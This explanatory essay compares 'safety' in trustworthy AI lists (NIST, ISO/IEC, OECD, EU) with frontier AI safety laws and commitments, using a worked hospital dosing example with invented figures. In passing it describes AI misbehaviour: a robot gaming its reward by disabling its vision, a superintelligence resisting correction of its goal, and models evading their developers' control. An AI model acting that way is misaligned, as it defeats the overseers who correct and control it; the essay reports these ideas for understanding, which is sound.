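# What "safety" means in trustworthy AI lists and in frontier AI safety

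## Background: why "safe AI" has two meanings

When people call artificial intelligence (AI) "safe", they may mean that a particular product does not put anyone in unacceptable danger where it is used. They may also mean that the most capable AI models will not cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. Both meanings have a long history, and a product can be safe in the first sense even if the model inside it is unsafe in the second.

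Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an assistant that proposes a dose based on a patient's weight, kidney function and prescription. The assistant runs on a general-purpose AI model that the hospital rents from the company that trained it. After a year, the chief pharmacist calls the assistant safe because wrong doses are rare and a second check catches them before they reach a patient. A researcher who tests the same model calls it unsafe because it could give someone real help in making a weapon. Both can be right, because the pharmacist is talking about doses on a ward and the researcher is talking about what anyone with access to the model could do with it.

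Governments and international bodies draw up trustworthy AI lists, which set out the properties they want AI systems to have. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven: safety, reliability for the intended use, the ability to withstand attacks and unexpected events, accountability and transparency, understandable outputs, privacy protection, and fairness. It describes a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Trustworthy AI lists usually use "safe" in this sense, which we can call deployment safety because it always applies to a given system in a given use.

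The researcher is concerned with frontier safety, which means preventing catastrophes that frontier models could cause or enable. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The two people are also judging different things. The researcher is judging a model, which is the trained network, while the other person is judging a system, which is the product around the model, together with its tools, users and setting. The hospital's system may be one of thousands that use the same model.

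### Harm, hazard and risk

Much of the basic vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong dose on the assistant's screen. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how often a harmful event occurs, and how easily they can avoid or limit the harm. The same tenfold overdose on the screen is therefore a smaller risk on a ward where a pharmacist checks every order than on a night shift where nobody does.

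NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which contains the list, defines risk similarly, except that the consequences can be good as well as bad. In safety engineering, risk covers only harm.

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. That level also depends on what is technically achievable, what the product has to do and how much protection costs. Standards committees need to review it when better technology makes a lower risk affordable. A dosing assistant could therefore stop being safe without any change to its software, if cheap improvements elsewhere led people to expect fewer errors.

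*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, separates AI accidents, which happen despite good intentions, from misuse, in which a person intends harm, and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Misalignment matters most for frontier safety when it leads to loss of control, meaning that a system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The pharmacist is worried about accidents, and the researcher is worried about misuse.

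Safety engineers use "misuse" without implying malice. In Guide 51, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour, such as a nurse consulting an adult dosing assistant about a child. In writing about frontier models, "misuse" normally implies that someone intends harm.

### Safety engineering and acceptable risk

In 1976 William Lowrance published *Of Acceptable Risk*, the result of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial about the book, Davis (1976) stressed that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, not evaluate safety, and that the public or its representatives must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. On this view, the pharmacist's error counts are a measurement, and the word "safe" adds a judgement that the remaining errors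 are few enough. More data would make the measurement more precise, but someone with the standing to make that judgement would still have to make it.

The standards bodies kept this two-part structure. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase taken from a 1986 guide to standardization terms. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses a slightly narrower definition. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) explains that the unacceptable risk is of physical injury or damage to people's health, including when that harm results from damage to property or the environment.

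IEC's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis finds that, once the cover rises 5 mm, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then establishes how dependable this response has to be, based on how severe an injury could be (from a bruised hand to an amputation) and how often workers might lift the cover (from many times a day to less than once a month). In this example, the response must meet level 2 of four "safety integrity levels", where 4 is the most demanding. The requirement covers the switch, circuit, motor and brake together, because nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment. IEC lists radiotherapy dose controls and decision-support tools among the systems that can fall under the standard, so the hospital's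 assistant is close to the kinds of system it can cover.

Tying safety to acceptance is awkward because people accept risks for the sake of benefits, and a benefit does not make a danger any smaller. A patient who agrees to a hazardous operation because the alternative is death accepts the risk without believing the operation is safe. Since ISO/IEC allow usefulness and cost to influence the tolerable level of risk, a very useful product may count as safe at a level of danger that would rule out a useless one. Readers who take "safe" to describe only how dangerous something is will miss this.

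ISO/IEC wrote that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas some risk remains in every product. They advised drafters to replace the word with a description of the objective wherever possible, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". By the same rule, a supplier would do better to write that the dosing assistant blocks doses above the hospital's maximum than that it is safe.

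Guide 51 also sets an order for reducing risk. Designers should first remove the hazard through design, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. For the dosing assistant, this might mean restricting it to doses from an approved table, then adding a limit on the infusion pump, then training the nurses. The procedure starts from a list of likely users and an intended use. A hospital can supply these for its dosing assistant, but doing so is much harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers include hospitals, schoolchildren and software firms.

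*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds a second reason why the older methods do not fully carry over: software safety engineering relies on a control structure that humans have explicitly programmed. A trained model has no such structure, because its behaviour emerges from the data and training method its developers choose.

### Advanced AI and the problem of accidents

The other meaning of "safe AI" grew out of concern about machines that did not yet exist. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, would raise issues "quite distinct" from those of existing automation. Its designers would choose its original goals. Once running, it might be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it, and it would have no reason to correct a bad goal,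 because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. A well-meaning team could therefore make one mistake and end up with a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Bostrom called what the designers needed to achieve "friendliness", a term he took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's own work approached AI in the same terms. His draft chapter (Yudkowsky, 2007) appeared in a book on global catastrophic risks, alongside other such threats. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines might become smart enough to make themselves smarter, and then use each gain to find further improvements. Their institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion", a single event after which there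 might be no second attempt. This is a different aim from keeping the risk of a particular product tolerable.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering. Writing from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, they chose accidents as their topic. An accident, in their sense, occurs when a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only an informal one, and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where the design process had gone wrong and illustrated them with a fictional office-cleaning robot:

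- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but the office staff have no time to rule on every object.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out mopping methods, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
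- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems arise from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is right but takes too much time or money to check often. The remaining two problems concern the learning process. The hospital's assistant could face distributional shift, for example, if its model had learned mainly from adult records and a children's ward began using the assistant.

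Side effects are surprisingly hard to rule out, as the paper's discussion shows. One option is to penalise the robot for any change to the room, measured as the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present and initial states. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. Passivity can also be dangerous, though, for instance if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Another option is to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry about its future state. But this measure can miss large effects, since a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit.

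Amodei and colleagues set the extreme scenarios aside because they thought discussion of superintelligent agents could become speculative and imprecise, and that practical problems with existing techniques were a more productive place to start. They expected these problems to become more important as systems became more autonomous. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) accordingly treats the paper as a technical version of the older worry, and connects negative side effects with Bostrom's paperclips. The definition of an accident fits both a cleaning robot and a paperclip maker, since in each case the result differs from what the designers wanted.

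It fits the researcher's complaint about the hospital's model less well. A model that helps a person make a weapon has done what that person asked. This could still count as an accident from the developer's side if the developer meant the model to refuse, but unlike a broken vase, the harm depends on somebody's intent. Research agendas later widened. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues added resilience to adversaries, monitoring, and the safety of the wider context, including cyber threats that AI makes worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original definitions to real cases and examined what a classification by technical design step leaves out.

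### How insiders came to use the term

David Krueger, a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that researchers worried about existential risk (here, the risk that AI could destroy the world or cause human extinction) adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. Krueger thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked. Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the institute, was happy to be an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Others had popularised the longer phrase to restore the focus on existential risk.

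Meanwhile, "alignment" had come into use as a narrower term. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger explains it as the problem of making an AI system that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. By 2021, "alignment" had become the more popular term for technical work on existential risk. Since then, "AI safety" has become common shorthand for existential safety, though it still covers a larger set of concerns. A researcher recently told Krueger that they just did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

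This is one participant's recollection, and the motive in it is Krueger's interpretation. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for their practical framing, which was precision. The 2015 date for when the two lineages met is also approximate. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) list a 2013 work by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox among those that treat AI safety as continuous with safety engineering. They also hold that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". It does seem clear that the phrase never had one settled meaning, even among people who used it every day.

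The essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, about artificial general intelligence, records a preference for the term "alignment" over "AI safety", partly because people hear "AI safety" as a promise never to take any risks. Guide 51 raises a similar concern about the word "safe".

Governments took up both meanings in 2023. In January, NIST published its framework, which uses "safe" in the engineering sense and recommends learning from safety work in transport and healthcare. In November, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present signed a declaration that focused particularly on frontier models and possible catastrophic harm.

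## What trustworthy AI lists mean by "safe", and how to test a system against it

Trustworthy AI lists vary a good deal in wording. The NIST framework is a convenient starting point because it has a separate heading and definition for safety.

### The NIST definition, phrase by phrase

Section 3.2 of the framework, "Safe", is about 200 words long. It opens with a definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness terms from ISO and IEC, which also wrote Guide 51. As NIST applies the definition, AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment".

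The definition concerns states of danger, so a system can fail it before anyone gets hurt. If the hospital's assistant shows a tenfold overdose and the nurse starts to draw it up, the patient is in danger even if a colleague steps in. Guide 51 allows for tolerable risk, but the 2022 wording, read literally, does not. Under the defined conditions, the dangerous state should not occur at all, a standard no hospital could meet for any drug or device. NIST does allow for some risk in *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, which warns that trying to eliminate all negative risk can be counterproductive because some incidents and failures will happen anyway. In practice, then, "safe" in the NIST list means roughly what it means in Guide 51.

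The definition leaves out discrimination and loss of privacy because NIST covers them under other headings. The headings can overlap. If the assistant proposed too little pain relief for patients of one ethnic group, it would treat them unfairly and also endanger their health. According to *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024), safety engineers traditionally looked at physical injury, then added damage to property, and more recently psychological well-being and the environment. People who discuss AI safety often also include bias, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. Habli wants developers to address all of these harms, but ties the specialist methods of safety engineering to physical and psychological harm.

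The phrase "under defined conditions" limits the claim more than any other. For the dosing assistant, the conditions might be adult patients on general wards, recent weights in kilograms, nurses who have completed the training, and a second check of every dose. Under the definition, the assistant doesn't have to be safe outside those conditions, such as on a children's ward. NIST doesn't say who should define the conditions, and a supplier who drafts them has a reason to keep them narrow, because almost any system is safe under narrow enough conditions. An assistant that is safe only if a pharmacist recalculates every dose by hand meets the definition but is of little use. Readers of a safety claim should therefore look for the conditions first, then find out whether people use the system that way.

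NIST covers unexpected settings under "valid and reliable", where it asks for robustness. This includes keeping harm to people low when a system is used in a setting nobody planned for. Deliberate attacks come under "secure and resilient". A wrong dose on the children's ward could therefore count as a failure of robustness without formally contradicting the claim that the system is safe, even though it harms a child. Anyone who checks a system against section 3.2 alone will miss such cases.

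Section 3.2 ranks safety risks by severity. Those that could cause serious injury or death need the most urgent attention and the most thorough management. If the assistant's most common fault is a slow screen that delays painkillers, and its rarest is a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner, the overdose comes first, however rare it is. The opening chapter has a slightly different rule, which gives top priority to the risks the organisation judges highest in the context of use. Since NIST defines risk by likelihood as well as severity, the two rules can rank a fatal but extremely unlikely fault differently, and the framework does not specify which rule takes precedence.

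NIST recommends keeping systems safe through responsible design, clear information for the organisations that deploy them, responsible decisions by those organisations and their users, and documentation of risks based on real incidents. It also recommends simulation, testing in the setting of use, real-time monitoring, and a way for people to intervene or shut a system down when it behaves unexpectedly. Unlike ISO/IEC in Guide 51, NIST does not rank these measures, so a supplier could leave a hazard in the design, issue an excellent manual, and still cite section 3.2 in its defence.

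The section ends with advice to take cues from safety work in transport and healthcare and to follow existing guidelines for the sector. For a hospital, this means applying its rules on medication errors to the assistant as it would to any other source of doses. The lessons from the two fields also differ. Habli contrasts a driverless car, in which the software controls the vehicle directly, with a clinical decision-support tool, which affects the patient through a clinician who is supposed to make the final decision. The tool's safety depends partly on whether doctors can detect its biases and whether a short-staffed hospital relies on it too heavily, neither of which can be measured by testing the software alone.

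### Whether the revised framework changes the definition

NIST is revising the framework, so anyone who quotes section 3.2 should check that it is still current. In mid-2026, NIST's main page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". No new text had appeared by early December 2026.

The instruction to revise came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a blog post for people who run risk programmes, the plan required NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Section 3.2 mentions none of these. The word "environment" in its definition comes from an international vocabulary and means something that a system can damage, such as the river below a chemical plant. The plan therefore gives NIST no reason to change the definition,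 though it could still do so.

The framework's name is less certain. In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The agency's general page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), already has the new title, but at the end of September it still listed the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework". A revised edition may therefore have a title that a search for "AI" will not find.

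### How other official lists word it

The wording varies across five other official texts. In April 2019 an expert group presented *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019). A month later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024). In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for federal agencies' use of AI outside defence and national security. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) gave British regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued *Mitigating AI Risk*, a set of guidelines for the owners and operators of critical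 infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

| Text | Harms that count | What the text asks people to assess | Does safety stand alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, section 3.2 (2023) | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | A system under defined conditions | Yes, as one of seven characteristics |
| EU expert group, "technical robustness and safety" (2019) | Harm to living beings or the environment, including people's mental integrity | A system in its specific use case | No. It shares a heading with security, accuracy and reliability |
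| OECD principle 1.4 (2019, revised 2024) | "Unreasonable" safety or security risks; since 2024, also damage to the integrity of information | A system throughout its lifecycle, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | No. It shares a principle with robustness and security |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | No list | A federal agency's application of AI | No. It shares a principle with security and resilience |
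| UK government principle (2023) | No list; regulators judge the risks in their sectors | An application of AI in its sector | No. It shares a principle with security and robustness |
| DHS guidelines (2024) | The same four as NIST, including harms that nobody expected | An operator's own use of AI in critical infrastructure | It has its own definition, but the guidelines treat safety and security together |

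DHS follows NIST most closely and credits it with the definition, but adds that safety also involves making expected harms less probable and unexpected harms less possible. The part about unexpected harms is hard to test, since nobody can list them in advance. An operator can only prepare for them indirectly, for example by keeping a manual way to run the water pumps.

The OECD text is the most explicit about conditions. It names "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", whereas NIST leaves the conditions for somebody to define. If it is foreseeable that a nurse on a children's ward will try the dosing assistant, the supplier could not meet the OECD principle by excluding children's wards in the small print. The OECD sets its limit at "unreasonable" risk. In its explanation, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD points out that consumer protection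 law and similar rules already identify unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to determine how far those rules apply to AI.

*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) shows how the revision changed what comes under the heading of safety. The OECD added mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, and a call to protect the integrity of information. It also moved the provisions on risk management from principle 1.4 (robustness, security and safety) to the principle on accountability. Giardini and Fritz sort national AI rules by the OECD principle they match, so after the update they moved rules on risk assessment and monitoring to accountability. The share of rules under principle 1.4 fell, although no country had changed its law. Someone who counts "safety rules" by heading could easily mistake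 this for a retreat from safety.

Four of the texts put safety under a joint heading, which can hide what a supplier has tested. Informa Connect lists four components of the EU group's "technical robustness and safety": resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. A supplier with good accuracy figures has evidence on one of the four. If its brochure says the assistant meets the requirement for "technical robustness and safety", a hospital may believe that somebody has also examined what happens when the assistant fails. The fallback component covers this, including whether the system switches to fixed rules or calls for a human operator.

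The UK principle is even less specific. National Law Review reports that, under this principle, AI applications should function "in a secure, safe and robust way", but the principle defines none of the three words. The British government intended regulators to define them. *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) explains that regulators could apply the principles at their own discretion at first, and that a legal duty to have regard to them might follow. A claim to satisfy this principle is therefore hard to check without knowing which regulator's guidance the supplier had in mind.

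Despite these differences, every row of the table concerns an application or system in some context. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes the EU group as saying that its assessment list should be fitted to the specific use case. The group also warned that completing the list is not evidence of legal compliance. Executive Order 13960 requires agencies to use each application only for the purposes its developers trained it for. According to the summary in ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024), DHS tells operators to understand "your individual AI use context" before they measure anything.

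### The test in order, with a hospital's numbers

NIST sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a copy of the framework in a database of AI policy documents, includes NIST's caution that the actions within these functions are neither a checklist nor necessarily in order. Safety engineering offers a workable order for a hospital to follow: define the use, list the hazards, estimate the risk, set the tolerable level, add protections, and monitor. The hospital's numbers from here on are invented.

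The chief pharmacist first writes down what the assistant will be used for. Nurses on adult wards ask it for a dose about 10,000 times a month, and each dose is checked again before the patient receives it. A November 2026 framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US regulator, also starts with "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" and classifies risk afterward. Without a written use, the pharmacist could not tell which errors to count or which patients they might affect.

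The pharmacist next lists the hazards. The assistant might misplace a decimal point, use an outdated patient weight, overlook failing kidneys or confuse two drugs with similar names. It might also go offline after the nurses have lost the habit of working out doses by hand, which is a hazard even though no wrong dose appears. The pharmacist then traces how each hazard could lead to harm. A wrong dose on the screen injures a patient only if the nurse accepts it, the second check misses it, and the error is large enough to matter for that drug and that patient.

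That chain gives the pharmacist something to calculate. Let $N$ be the number of queries a month, $e$ the share of answers that are dangerously wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the second check catches, and $s$ the share of the remaining errors that cause serious harm. The expected number of serious harms a year is then

$$H = 12 \times N \times e \times (1 - c) \times s$$

With 10,000 queries and an error rate of 0.5%, the assistant gives 50 dangerously wrong answers a month. The second check catches 98% of them, so one a month gets through. If one in ten of those causes serious harm, the hospital should expect 0.1 serious harms a month, or 1.2 a year.

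These inputs are not equally reliable. The pharmacist can measure the error rate by running the assistant on the hospital's own past cases, which is what NIST means by testing in the domain of use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 NIST draft that goes further, with a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Measuring the catch rate requires an audit of the wards. The share of uncaught errors that cause serious harm is mostly a clinical judgement, and because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling that share doubles the result. Habli calls risk a social construct because so much depends on uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as how people will use the tool in practice.

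The hospital now needs a tolerable level of risk, which NIST does not set. *Framing Risk* leaves it to existing rules for the sector or profession or, where there are none, to the organisation itself. Habli would add that patients or their representatives should take part, because it matters who bears an unacceptable risk and what they get in return. Suppose the hospital settles on one serious harm in ten years, or 0.1 a year. The assistant's estimated 1.2 a year is 12 times that limit. It would be wise to set the limit before anyone sees the estimate, since people who have seen it may be tempted to choose a limit that the assistant meets.

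The assistant may exceed the hospital's limit and still cause less harm than the method it replaced. If doses worked out by hand caused two serious harms a year, removing the assistant would injure more people, so the hospital has a good reason to keep it running while improving it. NIST acknowledges the need for some human baseline but finds it difficult to set one systematically, because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. Habli warns against treating clinicians' past performance as the main benchmark when the circumstances have changed. A rate of 1.2 a year is still not tolerable to a hospital that has chosen 0.1, and the pharmacist would do better to report both figures than to call the assistant safe because it beats the old method.

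The hospital can bring the figure down in several ways. Guide 51 puts design first, and by design alone the assistant would have to cut its dangerous errors from one answer in 200 to about one in 2,400. Better checking can achieve the same reduction:

| Share of dangerous errors that the checks catch | Errors that get through in a month | Expected serious harms a year | Compared with the limit of 0.1 |
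|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 1.2 | 12 times too many |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6 times too many |
| 99.5% | 0.25 | 0.3 | 3 times too many |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.06 | Within the limit |

The threshold is about 99.83%. One way to reach 99.9% is to add a dose limit on the infusion pump that stops 95% of the errors that the second check misses. This works only if the pump catches errors that people overlook. If somebody enters the wrong weight, the second checker and the pump may both use it and accept the dose. If the pump stops only half of the remaining errors, there would still be 0.6 serious harms a year, six times the limit.

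At 99.9%, the assistant meets the limit, with 0.06 serious harms a year, or about one every 17 years. NIST calls this remaining risk "residual risk" and expects the provider to document it so that users know about it. But if uncaught errors cause serious harm one time in five instead of one time in ten, the figure doubles to 0.12 and the assistant fails. A hundred hospitals that each meet the limit at 0.06 could together expect six serious harms a year, and a national regulator may find that total less acceptable than each hospital finds its own risk.

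To be 95% confident that the checks catch more than 99.83% of dangerous errors, the hospital would have to see them catch about 1,800 in a row, which would take three years at 50 errors a month. Planting false doses in a simulation would be faster, but staff who expect a test may check more carefully than they do on a normal night shift. Habli addresses such uncertainty with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, in which the hospital sets out its assumptions so that others can challenge them.

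The pharmacist who calls the assistant safe after one year without a serious harm may just have been lucky. Even at the original rate of 1.2 serious harms a year, the hospital has roughly a 30% chance of a year with none, assuming that the harms occur independently.

Monitoring should therefore track events that happen more often than injuries. On these figures, dangerous errors that get past the checks are ten times as common as serious harms, and the hospital can count them whether or not a patient suffers. If the catch rate is 99.9%, there is only about a one in a hundred chance of two such errors in the same three months, so the pharmacist should investigate at once if that happens. The supplier may have updated the model, or the nurses may have grown to trust the assistant and stopped checking closely. A drop in the catch rate from 99.9% to 99.5% would put the hospital at three times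 its limit, and few people on the wards would notice it. Monitoring is of little use if nobody can switch the assistant off, so the OECD's call for ways to override or decommission a system applies here.

### The wording does not exclude catastrophe

The NIST definition covers catastrophes as well as small accidents, so it does not support a division by scale between the lists and frontier safety. A system that helped to start a pandemic would endanger human life, and the definition sets no upper limit on the danger. *Framing Risk* includes whole societies and the planet among those that can suffer harm. It also says that development and deployment should cease safely when "catastrophic risks" are present, until people can manage the risks. Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. That would cover a pandemic too, although Habli complains of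 an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats".

The pharmacist's list contains no catastrophes because the test starts from a defined use. Each hazard begins with a nurse who needs a dose for a patient, and no plausible chain of events leads from there to a biological weapon. Anyone who wanted the model's help with a weapon would probably reach it through some other product. That hazard lies outside the use the hospital wrote down, so the pharmacist has not overlooked anything. By contrast, an operator who applies the same definition to software that balances a national power grid could find very large disasters on the list, because that use itself puts millions of people at risk.

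The OECD has also narrowed its principles by choosing which risks they address. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* describes the principles as addressing tangible risks, such as those in cybersecurity, misuse and privacy, "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation handles by other means, including horizon scanning. That decision was about where to discuss the scenarios, and the wording of principle 1.4 would still let a government treat a catastrophe as an unreasonable safety risk if it thought the misuse or adverse conditions behind the catastrophe were realistic.

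### A general-purpose model has no single defined use

The test is harder to apply to the model itself, because it fails at the first step. Habli considers hazard analysis feasible, though challenging, for AI with a narrow task such as reading traffic signs. It is much harder for general-purpose AI, which often comes without any context, and Habli thinks many developers deliberately avoid specifying one. A supplier of traffic-sign software can start by asking what happens if the software misreads a "slow down" sign in fog, but the company behind the hospital's model has no equivalent question to start from.

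The developer could analyse one use, such as the hospital's assistant, but the result would apply to no other customer. It could try to list every use, but customers keep inventing new ones. The EU AI Act and NIST's Generative AI Profile each offer such developers a different starting point, which shows that the lists alone were not enough.

Dividing the work between the developer and its customers helps only in part. NIST observes that organisations that develop AI systems often lack information about how people may use them, and that deployers may not recognise risks that their own uses create. Habli adds that even a deployer with a clear use case often has no access to the model or to its training and test data, and so cannot accurately assess how likely harm is. Although the hospital knows its wards, it has to estimate the error rate without examining the model. The developer can examine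 the model but has no sensible value for anything in the formula, because $N$ would have to include every query from every customer, and $s$ would have to average the harm from a wrong dose with the harm from a wrong homework answer.

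## What frontier AI safety means, and how to test a model against it

A general-purpose model has no single defined use, so frontier safety starts from the disasters a model might contribute to. Governments and developers list the ones they want to prevent, then ask whether a model could cause one, or help someone cause one, whoever is using it. A short list makes the work manageable but leaves out most of the ways AI can hurt people, including wrong drug doses on a hospital ward.

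### What governments and companies agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union set out this meaning in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The declaration used "frontier" AI to mean the most capable general-purpose models and some narrow systems with similarly harmful capabilities. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either from people misusing a model on purpose or from unintended problems in controlling it. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

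The Bletchley Declaration gives no figure for how much harm is catastrophic. Near the start, it also calls for all AI to be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, which is the language of the trustworthy AI lists. A supplier who claims to follow the declaration could therefore mean "safe" in either sense.

At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The thresholds resemble tolerable risk in Guide 51, except that the company that creates the risk also sets the limit, with input from its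 home government "as appropriate".

Technology executives signed another accord in September 2026, around the time of a White House summit (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't change the legal definitions of catastrophe. A company's signature is also weaker evidence about a particular model than a published test result.

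### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California and New York have passed frontier AI laws that define catastrophe in numerical terms. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

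Both laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

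- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so one death and 50 serious injuries would exceed the threshold. The model does not have to be the only cause. California excludes the risk from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, so a model does not pose a catastrophic risk merely by repeating dangerous information from a public textbook.

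The thresholds are political choices. The first version of New York's law used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 people. An amendment replaced that term with California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 300 people with a model's help would be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition. Someone who reads that a model poses no "catastrophic" or "severe" risk needs to know whose threshold the writer used.

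The laws also cover only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The amount of computing used in training does not track danger exactly. California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of their statute, available in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

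### How the definitions treat loss of control

Loss of control usually means a loss that people cannot readily undo. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's statute refers to a model evading "the control of its frontier developer or user", which is broader in one way because the evasion does not have to last. If a model escaped its operators' control for an hour and disabled a hospital network before they shut it down, the event could count under the statute. A researcher using the stricter meaning might call it a serious incident but not a loss of control.

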